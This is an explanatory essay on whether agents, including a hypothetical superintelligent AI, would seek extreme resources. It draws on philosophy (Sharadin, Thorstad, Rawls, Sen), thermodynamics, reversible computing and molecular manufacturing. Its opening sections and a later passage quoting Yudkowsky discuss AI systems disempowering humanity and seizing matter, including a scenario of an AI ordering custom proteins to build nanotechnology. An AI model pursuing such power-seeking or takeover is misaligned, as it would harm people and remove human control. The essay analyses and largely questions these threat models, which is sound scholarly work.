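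Sharadin calls goals with no natural stopping point, such as calculating digits of pi, open-ended. He replies that nobody has shown that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have are open-ended. He adds that even when extreme resources would be more useful to have than moderate ones, pursuing them is harder and can fail in more devastating ways. For example, he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. This reply is strong for an agent with capable rivals or poor tools, but weaker for one that could launch one of Bostrom's self-copying probes with almost no effort or risk.

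On the fit-based account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes this goal with each grain it counts. Acquiring energy or money doesn't change the count, so it doesn't promote the goal. On this account, acquiring resources promotes a goal only if the goal itself involves having them.

The fit-based reading blocks the argument, but it also excludes much ordinary preparation. Buying flour doesn't make the world contain more cake, yet someone who wants to bake a cake has an instrumental reason to buy flour. Sharadin notes that defenders of the fit-based account usually combine it with a probabilistic one. The argument about resources then depends again on whether extreme amounts improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal. His case against the premise therefore rests mainly on the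 probabilistic reading, and on how many goals need more than moderate resources.

### From helping a goal to disempowering humanity

Thorstad calls the claim about value Goal Realization and the claim about pursuit Goal Pursuit. The third and strongest claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue such things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Even if a resource were useful for every goal, that would directly support only Goal Realization.

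The distinction between goals and agents matters because an agent usually has more than one goal, as in Thorstad's bank example. He thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could achieve it. A flaw in an AI system's goals would not necessarily lead to catastrophe either. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal but no reason to take over the world.

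Thorstad describes two kinds of flaw serious enough to lead an agent to disempower people. The agent might give far too little weight to the harm of doing so, or it might value some other goal so highly that the amount it could feasibly achieve would outweigh that harm. He doubts that training would produce either flaw. As evidence, he asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and gave moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise considerations its instructions left out, but it is much weaker evidence about what a far more capable agent would do if it could take control.

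Thorstad also rejects the idea that we can predict an agent's values by counting the values it might have had. He gives the example that he would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. We can describe a person with the opposite preference by swapping the values of the two outcomes, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. A commenter on Gallow's draft similarly argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to an AI system's goals is to look at which goals its training tends to produce.

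How much an agent gains from each additional unit of a resource also affects whether one goal would outweigh its others. Suppose an agent counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 100 and each doubling of its resources as a gain of 10. It would disempower humanity only if doing so increased its resources by more than a factor of 1,024, which is ten doublings. If the total benefit from extra resources could never exceed 50, no amount of them would outweigh the loss.

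## All-purpose means in political philosophy

The idea that some means are worth having whatever one's ends is older than the debate about AI. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), the American philosopher John Rawls uses it to work out what a fair society would be like. People disagree about how to live, so a standard of fairness based on one view of the good life would favour those who hold that view. To avoid taking sides, Rawls compares people's shares of society's benefits in terms of primary goods, which he describes as things a rational person wants "whatever else he wants". The main ones are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of one's own worth. Sharadin sees Rawls's argument as an optimistic counterpart to Bostrom's, because it gives people a reason to cooperate.

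### What the claim does in Rawls's theory

Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". In this situation, which he calls the original position, nobody knows their own talents, social class or aims in life, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. If primary goods would help a person whatever her aims turn out to be, she can still rank societies by how much of these goods she could expect to have in each. Her uncertainty about her own goals resembles that of a researcher trying to predict what an AI system will do without knowing the system's goals.

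Rawls argues that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and association. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. To apply this last requirement, the difference principle, Rawls identifies the least advantaged by the primary goods, such as income and legal rights, that they can expect over a whole life. Officials can check these goods, but they can't easily measure happiness, and citizens would never agree on whose life was going best.

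A measure that combines several goods needs weights, so Rawls faces the same difficulty as anyone ranking resources that serve different goals. He reduces it by limiting what has to be weighed. Everyone has the same basic liberties, so these need no weight. He weighs the other goods only for the least advantaged, by asking which combination a typical member of that group would rationally prefer. He admits that this still relies on intuition. In the simplest version of the difference principle, he counts only income and wealth.

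Rawls's primary goods are meant to be general, but they aren't freely convertible. His first principle of justice has priority over his second, so society can't trade away anyone's basic liberties for economic gains, and an agreement to give up one's own would be void. He therefore has to justify each good separately, as he does in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (in Sen and Williams's 1982 collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*). Basic liberties allow people to form, revise and pursue a view of the good life. Freedom of movement and a choice of occupations allow them to act on that view and to change course. Positions of responsibility let them exercise their capacity for self-government, and the social conditions that support self-respect let them pursue their aims with confidence. Only income and wealth are on the list because of their exchange value, whereas the argument about AI relies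 much more on exchange.

### The objection that primary goods favour some ways of life

Rawls acknowledged in 1971 that some people might not want more primary goods, perhaps for religious reasons. He thought that in the original position they should still assume they would want more, since nobody has to accept a larger share. This answer works well for someone who is free to turn down a pay rise.

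In 1973, two critics raised objections that the hermit's case doesn't answer. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in a review of the book that primary goods are not equally valuable for every conception of the good. They suit people who want to follow their own path, but are less useful to those who think a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to live in a town where everyone keeps the Sabbath. He can afford to close his shop, but he also needs his neighbours to close theirs, and their liberties entitle them to stay open. Giving everyone more income and liberty could take him further from his goal.

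Adina Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), objected to the assumption that everyone prefers more wealth to less. She argued that this assumption would help produce a society based on that preference, and that such a society would be unacceptable to someone who discovered she was a socialist. Such a person could refuse extra income for herself, but she would still have to live in a society where other people pursued it.

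Both objections have less force against the argument about AI, because Rawls is distributing goods to everyone, whereas that argument concerns a single agent that gains resources for itself. If only the shopkeeper became rich, he could pay every other shop in town to close. Some goals would still be out of reach, such as having his neighbours keep the Sabbath out of piety, since neighbours he paid would be keeping it for the money.

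Rawls replied in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) that the preference for more wealth belongs to people in the original position, who don't know their aims, and doesn't imply that citizens would be acquisitive in ordinary life. Wealth is command over things that people can exchange, and a church or commune needs such things as much as an individual does. People with communal aims can form associations to pursue them. Rawls accepted that some ways of life might die out under free institutions, but denied that this would make the institutions unfair. In a later article, *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, he again rejected the charge of an arbitrary bias towards individualism.

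This reply works for communities whose members all want to belong, such as a monastery, which can pool its income and live by its own rules. The reply doesn't help the shopkeeper, who needs the cooperation of people who don't share his aim. Rawls could fairly say that justice doesn't require society to provide that cooperation, but primary goods would still be less useful to the shopkeeper than to his neighbours.

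### From what everyone wants to what citizens need

Rawls later narrowed the claim. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he calls his original account of primary goods a serious weakness of the book. It had left unclear whether something counts as a primary good because of human psychology alone, or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He settled on the second answer and redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate throughout their lives. He assumes that these citizens want to develop and exercise two capacities, one for a sense of justice and the other for forming, revising and pursuing a conception of the good.

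In his 1982 essay, Rawls argues that we can't identify primary goods by surveying people's final ends and working out which means they all require, because people may have few if any final ends in common. He also argues that society shouldn't try to help everyone achieve whatever they want, since some people might want to oppress others for its own sake. He asks only that primary goods support a sufficiently wide range of worthwhile lives. When he revised *A Theory of Justice*, he removed a sentence that called primary goods necessary means whatever one's system of ends, but kept the phrase about what a rational person wants whatever else he wants.

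None of this shows that income is useless for many human goals, and Rawls continued to call income and wealth all-purpose means. But he stopped relying on a general finding about what people want and appealed instead to an ideal of citizenship. A researcher trying to predict what an AI system will do can't do the same, because an ideal of what people should be able to expect from one another isn't evidence about what an agent with unknown goals would find useful.

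### Sen's objection and an example about mobility

In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford University, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) argued that a person's share of goods is a poor measure of advantage because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. His main example is a disabled man. The difference principle gives him neither more nor less on account of his disability. A utilitarian seeking the greatest total happiness would give him less than others if extra income added less to his happiness than to theirs. Someone who wanted everybody to be equally happy would give him more, unless a cheerful disposition already made him as happy as everyone else. Sen thinks the man has a claim to help even then, because he can't move about as others can.

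Sen calls the ability to do such things a basic capability. His other examples are being able to meet one's nutritional needs, have clothing and shelter, and take part in community life. He accuses Rawls of an element of "fetishism" for treating advantage as a matter of goods rather than a relationship between goods and people.

Sen writes that people convert goods into capabilities at different rates. Two people may be able to buy the same things at the same prices and still gain very different capabilities from them, so this kind of conversion is distinct from convertibility between resources.

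Suppose Ana and Ben each earn £2,000 a month and spend £1,700 on rent, food and other necessities, leaving £300 for travel. Ana takes the bus, which costs £3 a journey, so she can make 100 journeys a month. Ben uses a wheelchair that won't fit on the local buses, so he has to take taxis at £15 a journey and can make only 20. To make as many journeys as Ana, he would need £1,500 for travel and therefore an income of £3,200. But if the town bought buses with ramps, he could make 100 journeys on his present income. The rate at which he can convert income into travel therefore depends on the town's buses as well as on his body.

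Money helps both Ana and Ben to travel, so Sen's objection doesn't show that income lacks generality. It does show that we can't tell how much people can achieve from how much they have. Their different travel costs also make their behaviour harder to predict. Suppose each needs to make 40 journeys a month and has no use for more. Ana already has enough money for 100, whereas Ben is £300 short. If each could work overtime for £15 an hour, only Ben would have a reason to, even though an extra hour would pay for five journeys for Ana and only one for him. An agent that uses a resource inefficiently may therefore seek more of it than an efficient agent with the same goal.

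Rawls avoids much of this difficulty by assuming that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range. He wants to settle what is fair among such people before turning to harder cases. In the 1982 essay, he accepts that special medical needs will require a broader notion than primary goods, and suggests that Sen's notion of capabilities may be an essential complement. Sen had already argued that the problem goes beyond hard cases, because needs also vary with climate, location, working conditions, temperament and body size. But he accepts that differences in conversion would matter much less if people were very similar.

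### Which parts apply to arbitrary agents

Sen's objection is stronger for AI systems, because a program differs from a person far more than Ana differs from Ben. A loaf of bread can feed Ana or Ben, but a program can benefit from it only by selling it or giving it to someone whose help it needs. The usefulness of certain goods to people is therefore weak evidence that they would be useful to an arbitrary agent.

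Rawls's method of choosing without knowing one's goals could in principle apply to any agent, but Rawls says the case for primary goods presupposes general facts about people's wants and abilities, how they develop and how they depend on one another. Someone reasoning about agents that could have any goal has no comparable facts about their wants or development. Money would still have exchange value for an AI system that operates among people who will trade with it.

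Rawls's case for basic liberties applies less well to AI. He gives them priority partly because they protect people's ability to revise their aims, whereas Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to try to keep their final goals unchanged. Such an agent might want others to leave it alone, but it would have no use for an institution that protected its freedom to change those goals.

People also adapt their aims to their means. Rawls imagines one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He thinks it fair to give them equal incomes because citizens are responsible for their ends and can adjust those ends to the income they expect. Such adjustment may partly explain why a moderate income suits so many human plans. An agent with a fixed final goal can't make this adjustment, so it may need far more than it has,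 or things that nobody sells.

Even among people, Rawls's claim is not a prediction that they will seek as much as they can get. Those in the original position choose principles without giving anything up for the goods they hope to receive, like agents comparing positions they could have without any sacrifice. The citizens they represent are supposed to moderate their demands out of a sense of justice. Rawls can assume this sense of justice, human needs, and working institutions. An argument about agents with any goal has to start from something they could not avoid sharing, and the most promising candidate is the physics of the world they act in.

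## Free energy and negentropy as a universal currency

Free energy is the part of energy that can still do work. Every real process uses up some of it, so it is the most plausible physical example of a resource that any agent would need. The total amount of energy never changes, but energy can become unusable. When a kettle boils and then goes cold, all the energy that came through the plug still exists, but it has spread through the kitchen. Nobody can use it to boil the kettle again, because everything in the kitchen is now at the same temperature.

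### How surroundings determine what a store is worth

Physicists describe the kettle's cooling in terms of entropy, which depends on how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. A system with Ω equally likely arrangements has entropy

S = k ln Ω

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln is the natural logarithm. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero, so a warm room is at about 300 K.) By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls. It rises as the kettle cools, which is why the heat never gathers itself back into the water.

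For a system at the same temperature T as its surroundings, free energy is

F = U − TS

where U is the system's energy. The most work the system can do in any change is the amount by which F falls. Engineers often use a related quantity, exergy, which also covers systems hotter or colder than their surroundings. It is the most work a system could do on its way to equilibrium with them. If the system's volume and composition stay the same,

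Exergy = (U − U₀) − T₀(S − S₀)

where T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, and U₀ and S₀ are the energy and entropy the system will have once it reaches that temperature. Differences in pressure or chemical composition add further terms.

The same store can therefore be worth a lot in one place and nothing in another. An ideal engine that draws heat Q from a source at temperature T₁ can turn only part of it into work:

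Work = Q(1 − T₀/T₁)

An ideal engine can get 143 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat drawn from a hot spring at 350 K if the air is at 300 K, and 286 joules if the air is at 250 K. If the air is also at 350 K, it gets none. A store doesn't need to hold much energy to be a source of work. A block of ice contains less energy than the same mass of liquid water, but it can run an engine in a warm room, because some of the heat flowing from the room into the ice can be turned into work. It can't do this in a freezer at the same temperature as the ice.

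Negentropy is how far a system's entropy lies below the maximum it could have:

Negentropy = S_max − S

Dividing negentropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, converts it to bits. A system's exergy is the temperature of its surroundings, T₀, times the joint negentropy of the system and its surroundings, so each bit of negentropy can provide up to kT₀ ln 2 joules of work.

### The least cost of erasing a bit

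In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives his result from basic thermodynamics.

1. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before. That leaves one possible state, with an entropy of zero.
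3. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. By the definition of temperature, surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy when they absorb kT ln 2 of heat.
5. The cell has the same energy before and after, so somebody must supply this heat as work.

The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is the least heat released by erasing one bit. At 300 K it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a kilowatt-hour of electricity could erase at most 1.3 × 10²⁷ bits. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the radiation that fills space, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules.

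Refrigerating a computer in an ordinary room doesn't reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A chip at 3 K can release a hundredth as much heat per erasure as one at 300 K, but the refrigerator has to pump that heat up to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator releases 100 joules into the room for every joule it removes from the chip, which brings the total back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Only a computer in surroundings that cold, such as deep space, can benefit from the lower figure.

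Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first experimental test in 2012. They used a laser to hold a microscopic bead in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's path and the forces on it to calculate the heat released. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that the average heat approached kT ln 2 as they slowed the process.

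A review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), notes that early experiments with laser traps achieved only partial erasure because the experimenters couldn't fully control the traps' shape. A later group achieved complete erasure and reached the limit. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites other teams' tests of the principle with nanomagnets, a single atom and superconducting circuits. The review also describes a bit stored by a bead in one of two differently shaped traps, which took less than kT ln 2 to erase. The principle allows this because the kT ln 2 figure assumes that the two states have equal entropy. If the bead has more room to move in the trap for 0 than in the trap for 1, setting the bit to 0 reduces its entropy by less than k ln 2.

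### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could avoid it. Ordinary computers erase information constantly. For example, an AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the gate doesn't record which. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs, and flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1. Running it twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), there is no fundamental lower bound on the heat from such a gate.

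In 1973 Bennett showed that any computation can run reversibly. The computer saves every intermediate result, copies out the answer and then retraces its steps, which leaves its working memory blank again. This takes extra memory and more steps, but the computer has to dissipate the Landauer minimum of energy only for setting up the input and storing the answer.

It also has to run slowly. Driving a computation forward at a finite rate causes something like friction, and Bennett and colleagues note that the entropy this generates per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. But a slower computer gives random errors more time to occur during each operation, and correcting them requires erasure. If errors arrive at a constant rate, an operation that lasts a time t has an entropy cost of

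a/t + bt

where a and b are constants that depend on the hardware. The cheapest duration is √(a/b), at a cost of 2√(ab). Better hardware can bring this cost down, but any friction and errors at all keep it above zero.

Today's chips dissipate far more energy than the Landauer limit when they erase a bit. They store bits as electric charge and turn the energy of that charge into heat when they switch. Adiabatic circuits move the charge more gradually and return most of its energy to a special power supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary chip designs into reversible ones, explains that the charge can return only if the circuit also undoes the computation. Erasing a bit in conventional electronics therefore wastes the whole switching energy. The energy saved by a reversible design has to justify its extra wires, leftover outputs and undoing steps.

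A US government advisory group recommended reversible logic in 1984, and about a dozen research programmes have since made adiabatic test chips. The best-known recent one is Ice River, from the British startup Vaire. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* in May that Vaire expected its components to halve the electricity needed for many computations. In Vaire's tests that August, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder circuit. If these are ratios of conventional to actual energy use, the adder saved 29%, close to the Science News figure, and the simpler capacitor array saved 44%.

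These are modest savings on simple circuits. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the first chip's logic was deliberately simple, and that the second would aim to compete on performance, power and area. In 2026 the analyst Jon Peddie still described Vaire's chips as proof of concept rather than commercial deployment (Peddie, *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*). Vaire believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Superconducting circuits have come closer to the Landauer limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an eight-bit adder from 2019 that dissipated 24kT per junction, about 35 times the limit for one bit at the same temperature.

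Reversible computing lets an agent save energy by using more hardware. Earley told FirstPrinciples, a science website, that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use by a factor of four. That figure makes sense for power, because each operation uses half as much energy and the chip performs half as many operations per second. Two slowed chips then do the work of one full-speed chip with half the electricity, but this requires a second chip. An agent with plenty of hardware and patience could do the same computing with much less free energy, so its need for free energy depends on what else it has.

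### Whether to wait for a colder universe

The Landauer limit falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, therefore argue that a civilisation wanting as much computation as possible should gather resources now and use them much later. They offer this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. Their hypothesis is that the aliens are "aestivating", or sleeping through a hot season.

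The temperature of the background radiation that fills space falls as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will drop below the fixed minimum temperature of empty space, roughly 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

| Surroundings | Least heat per erased bit | Most erasures per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Warm room (300 K) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
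| Space today (3 K) | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Space in the far future (2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 1.4 × 10⁵⁹ |

Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass-energy of the Earth alone could power more computation in a much colder future universe than burning the whole observable universe would today. Reversible computing doesn't remove the reason to wait, they argue, because any civilisation will still have to correct errors and create blank memory. They assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and treat information processing as a good measure of how much value a civilisation could create.

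They also calculate that collecting the full gain would take a very long time. At around 10⁻³⁰ K, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from each erasure. They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, since below that temperature quantum effects rather than heat limit how reliably memory can store bits. Space will be that cold in about 270 billion years. A joule would then be enough for about 300 million times as many erasures as it is now, a large gain but far short of 10³⁰. Using energy more slowly also helps, because it keeps the civilisation cooler. If its own heat sets its temperature, cutting its power by a factor of 10,000 gives it ten times as many erasures from the same store of energy.

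Bennett and colleagues reply that the scarce resource is negentropy, and that a civilisation loses nothing by using it today. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any temperature. In surroundings at temperature T, the bit of negentropy yields kT ln 2 of work and the erasure requires kT ln 2, so the temperature cancels out. Each joule erases more bits in colder surroundings, but a bit of negentropy also yields fewer joules there.

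The mistake, in their view, was to assume that the entropy from erasures has to go into the background radiation. It could go into anything that isn't already at maximum entropy. Suppose a civilisation has two metal blocks, one at 400 K and one at 300 K, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An engine running between them can power the erasures and push the resulting entropy into the cooler block until both reach 350 K. The blocks' total entropy can rise by

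1,000 × ln(350² / (400 × 300)) = 20.6 joules per kelvin

which is enough to erase about 2 × 10²⁴ bits. No heat goes into space, so the temperature of space makes no difference. The universe is full of stars, planets and gas clouds at different temperatures, and a civilisation could use them in the same way.

Waiting pays only once a civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to equilibrium and has nothing left to exploit except the difference between that matter and the colder sky. Bennett and colleagues show that matter at temperature T₁, with a constant heat capacity C, can then pay for at most

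N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T₁/T − 1 − ln(T₁/T))

erasures when the background is at T. If the matter is at 6 K, waiting for the background to fall from 3 K to 0.3 K raises the number 52 times. A civilisation that starts at 3 K and keeps spending as the sky gradually cools gains almost nothing after its first round, because it never lets a large temperature difference build up.

Even at that stage, the civilisation could put off the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large empty container. As the sky and everything else cooled at different rates, the trapped radiation would become another store at a different temperature. This gives the civilisation a reason to take control of matter that is already in equilibrium and would otherwise be worthless. Bennett and colleagues conclude that it has no incentive to start waiting until it has taken control of all accessible matter and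 fully exploited it.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel's correction to the physics is convincing. Sandberg and colleagues treated all of a store's energy as free energy, which is true of few real stores. Sandberg confirmed to Bennett, Hanson and Riedel that they had summarised the original argument fairly. They are less sure about the very distant future, when the expanding universe may differ from their simple model and insulation may not be good enough. The correction matters most to a civilisation that can move entropy around with almost no waste, because one that could only dump its heat into space would still get more from each joule by waiting.

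In both papers, an agent that wants as much computation as possible has a reason to secure matter early, but the papers differ on whether it should then wait. On either account, an agent with a modest goal might be content with its own neighbourhood, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilisations whose desires have an upper limit might well stay at home.

### Where the comparison with money fails

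If every process could run infinitely slowly, negentropy would be an excellent currency for computing. Erasing a bit uses one bit of negentropy, and a blank bit provides one bit, because an agent can get kT ln 2 of work by letting it become random again. The amount used equals the amount recovered, a condition Krämer and del Rio call tight. The currency would also serve many goals. Bennett and colleagues point out that their reasoning applies equally to a civilisation that wants to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art, with friction in place of computing errors.

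But free energy can't be exchanged for everything an agent might need, as a universal currency could. For one thing, an agent may be unable to release it fast enough. A slice of bread holds about 300 kilojoules of chemical energy, roughly 100 times what a starter motor uses to start a car, but the motor needs about a kilowatt of electrical power for a few seconds, and a driver with a flat battery can't get that from bread. A data centre likewise needs its electricity continuously, so a large store of fuel is no help without enough generators to burn it.

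The usefulness of energy also depends on its form. Electricity turns into heat almost completely, whereas heat at 41 °C in surroundings at 25 °C can yield at most 5% of its energy as work. *Energy and Economic Theory* connects such losses to prices. When two forms convert into each other with little loss, their prices must stay close, because otherwise people would buy the cheaper form and convert it. When losses are large, industry converts in one direction only and the prices can diverge, which makes a joule of electricity a different good from a joule of warm water.

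The free energy an owner can extract from a store also depends on the owner's technology. Over its lifetime, a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass as energy. Sandberg and colleagues therefore regard starlight as a minor loss for a civilisation that can convert mass directly into energy, though it is nearly the whole supply for one that relies on sunlight. Location also matters, and they treat light that has already spread through space as too dilute to be worth collecting.

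Agents need matter as well as energy. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen called the view that only energy limits an economy the "energetic dogma". In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (Georgescu-Roegen 1979), he argued against it that "matter matters, too". Machines wear out, and their material scatters as dust and rust. He proposed a fourth law of thermodynamics, under which matter can never be completely recycled, however much energy is available.

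Ayres (1999), in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, denied that the second law implies any such limit. He argued that an industrial society could recycle everything indefinitely if it had a large stockpile of inactive materials and an outside source of exergy such as the sun. Some writers still defend the fourth law, and *The Material Entropy and the Fourth Law of Thermodynamics* (2023) uses it to compare fusion, solar and fission power.

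Ayres has the better argument about physics. Suppose copper has scattered until only one atom in a billion is copper. If the mixture behaves ideally, the least work needed to recover a mole of it at 300 K is about

RT ln(10⁹) ≈ 52 kilojoules

where R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin. That is less than a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per kilogram of copper. Any real process would use vastly more, because it would have to sort through a billion atoms to find each one. Georgescu-Roegen's warning is therefore sound as economics even though his law is not a law of physics. An agent with enough free energy and good enough sorting machinery could recover scattered copper, but if its surroundings contained no copper, ordinary machinery couldn't turn electricity into copper either. Free energy and materials are then complements, and more of one doesn't make up for having none of the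 other.

### Energy as a measure of economic value

Several writers and movements have seriously proposed using energy as money. Technocracy Inc., a North American movement that became prominent in the 1930s, wanted to replace money with energy certificates. According to the Technocracy Wiki, officials would calculate the energy needed to make every product, and each citizen would receive certificates for an equal share of the economy's production capacity. *From technocracy to net energy analysis* (Berndt, 1982) describes such energy theories of value as recurring.

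The idea returned in a more scientific form after the energy crisis of the 1970s. The ecological economist Robert Costanza estimated the energy embodied in goods, meaning all the energy used directly and indirectly to make them. *Embodied Energy and Economic Valuation* (Costanza 1980) included solar energy and the energy needed to supply labour and government services. Costanza found evidence that embodied energy was proportional to economic value, but Robert Herendeen disputed this. The two then wrote *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (Costanza and Herendeen 1984), which they called a partial resolution of their differences. In it they examined the objection that the proportionality was an artefact of how Costanza had handled the data.

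That objection is serious, because counting the energy used to support workers can create part of the correlation between embodied energy and price. If the analyst counts the energy in the food, heating and petrol that workers buy with their wages as part of the energy embodied in what they make, goods with higher wage costs will automatically have more embodied energy, and they will usually have higher prices too.

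Even a real correlation across industries wouldn't make energy the source of value. Suppose two villages use the same amount of diesel to drill wells, and only one finds water. The dry well has as much embodied energy as the other, but nobody will pay for it. Energy certificates would have the same problem. Two wines that took equal energy to make would cost the same, so the better one would sell out while the other stayed on the shelf.

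Embodied energy is also mostly gone by the time anyone owns the product. A glass bottle contains almost none of the free energy that the glassworks used to melt the sand, so the next owner can't recover it to run a computer. The owner could still sell the bottle, but the price would depend on demand for bottles.

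## Matter and the assumption of molecular manufacturing

Free energy can't replace missing materials, so an agent that builds things needs matter too. People who argue about AI goals often treat matter as one resource, as if a tonne of anything could become a tonne of anything else. The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, who wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In a later version, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), the AI uses the atoms to make paperclips.

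Yudkowsky made the original remark just after supposing that the AI had molecular nanotechnology, or something equally fast, and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. He imagined that a very fast AI might develop this technology about a week after learning to solve the protein folding problem, by ordering custom proteins from laboratories and using them as its first tools. He stressed that this was only a scenario he had thought up. Steelworks and chip factories have no use for a human body as raw material, so the remark applies only to an agent with much better technology.

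### Drexler's desktop factory

Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of products by precisely positioning molecules or atoms. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler attributed the difference in value between coal and diamonds, or sand and computer chips, to the arrangement of their atoms. He argued that existing technology cuts, heats and mixes atoms in "unruly herds", whereas molecular machines could handle them individually. As evidence that such machines can exist, he cited the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by following instructions copied from DNA. He expected engineers to start by designing proteins and then use them to build better tools.

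Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) turned the idea into an engineering proposal. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe his factory as working in three stages:

1. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and the machinery sorts them and turns them the right way round.
2. Tiny mills and robot arms press reactive molecules against a workpiece at chosen spots, so that bonds form there and nowhere else. This is called positional assembly.
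3. Larger machines join the resulting blocks into bigger ones, and still larger machines join those, until the product is finished.

The factory would weigh about a kilogram and make a one-kilogram product in about an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in that time. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed the proposal, lists other targets from the book, including positioning molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (roughly the width of a small atom) and having each device perform more than a million operations per second.

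The energy needed depends heavily on the raw material. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas 1999) gives an example from Drexler in which the factory makes diamond from a hydrocarbon by burning off the hydrogen. This releases about 15 million joules of free energy per kilogram of diamond. The machinery uses 3 million, which leaves a surplus of 12 million. But the surplus exists only because the feedstock is a fuel. A factory that took its carbon from carbon dioxide in the air would have to supply at least 33 million joules per kilogram, the amount that burning diamond releases.

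The energy needed also depends on the design. Freitas gives a range of 10⁵ to 10⁸ joules per kilogram for the chemical steps. The low end assumes nearly reversible reactions that nobody has developed. Freitas and Merkle report that a bacterium uses about 4.8 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram to copy itself. They calculate that another proposed assembler, powered by sound waves, would need 3.8 × 10¹² joules per kilogram, nearly 80,000 times as much as the bacterium.

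If a one-kilogram factory doubled every hour, its descendants would weigh about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms after 50 hours. That is more than all the carbon in the atmosphere, about 9 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. If the factories were building themselves out of that carbon, the last doubling alone would take at least 1.9 × 10²² joules, about 30 times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in an hour. Lack of energy would force growth to slow well before then, however fast the machinery could work.

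### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought such machines were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". He argued that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of what they held. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes the "magic fingers" passage in its account of the dispute.

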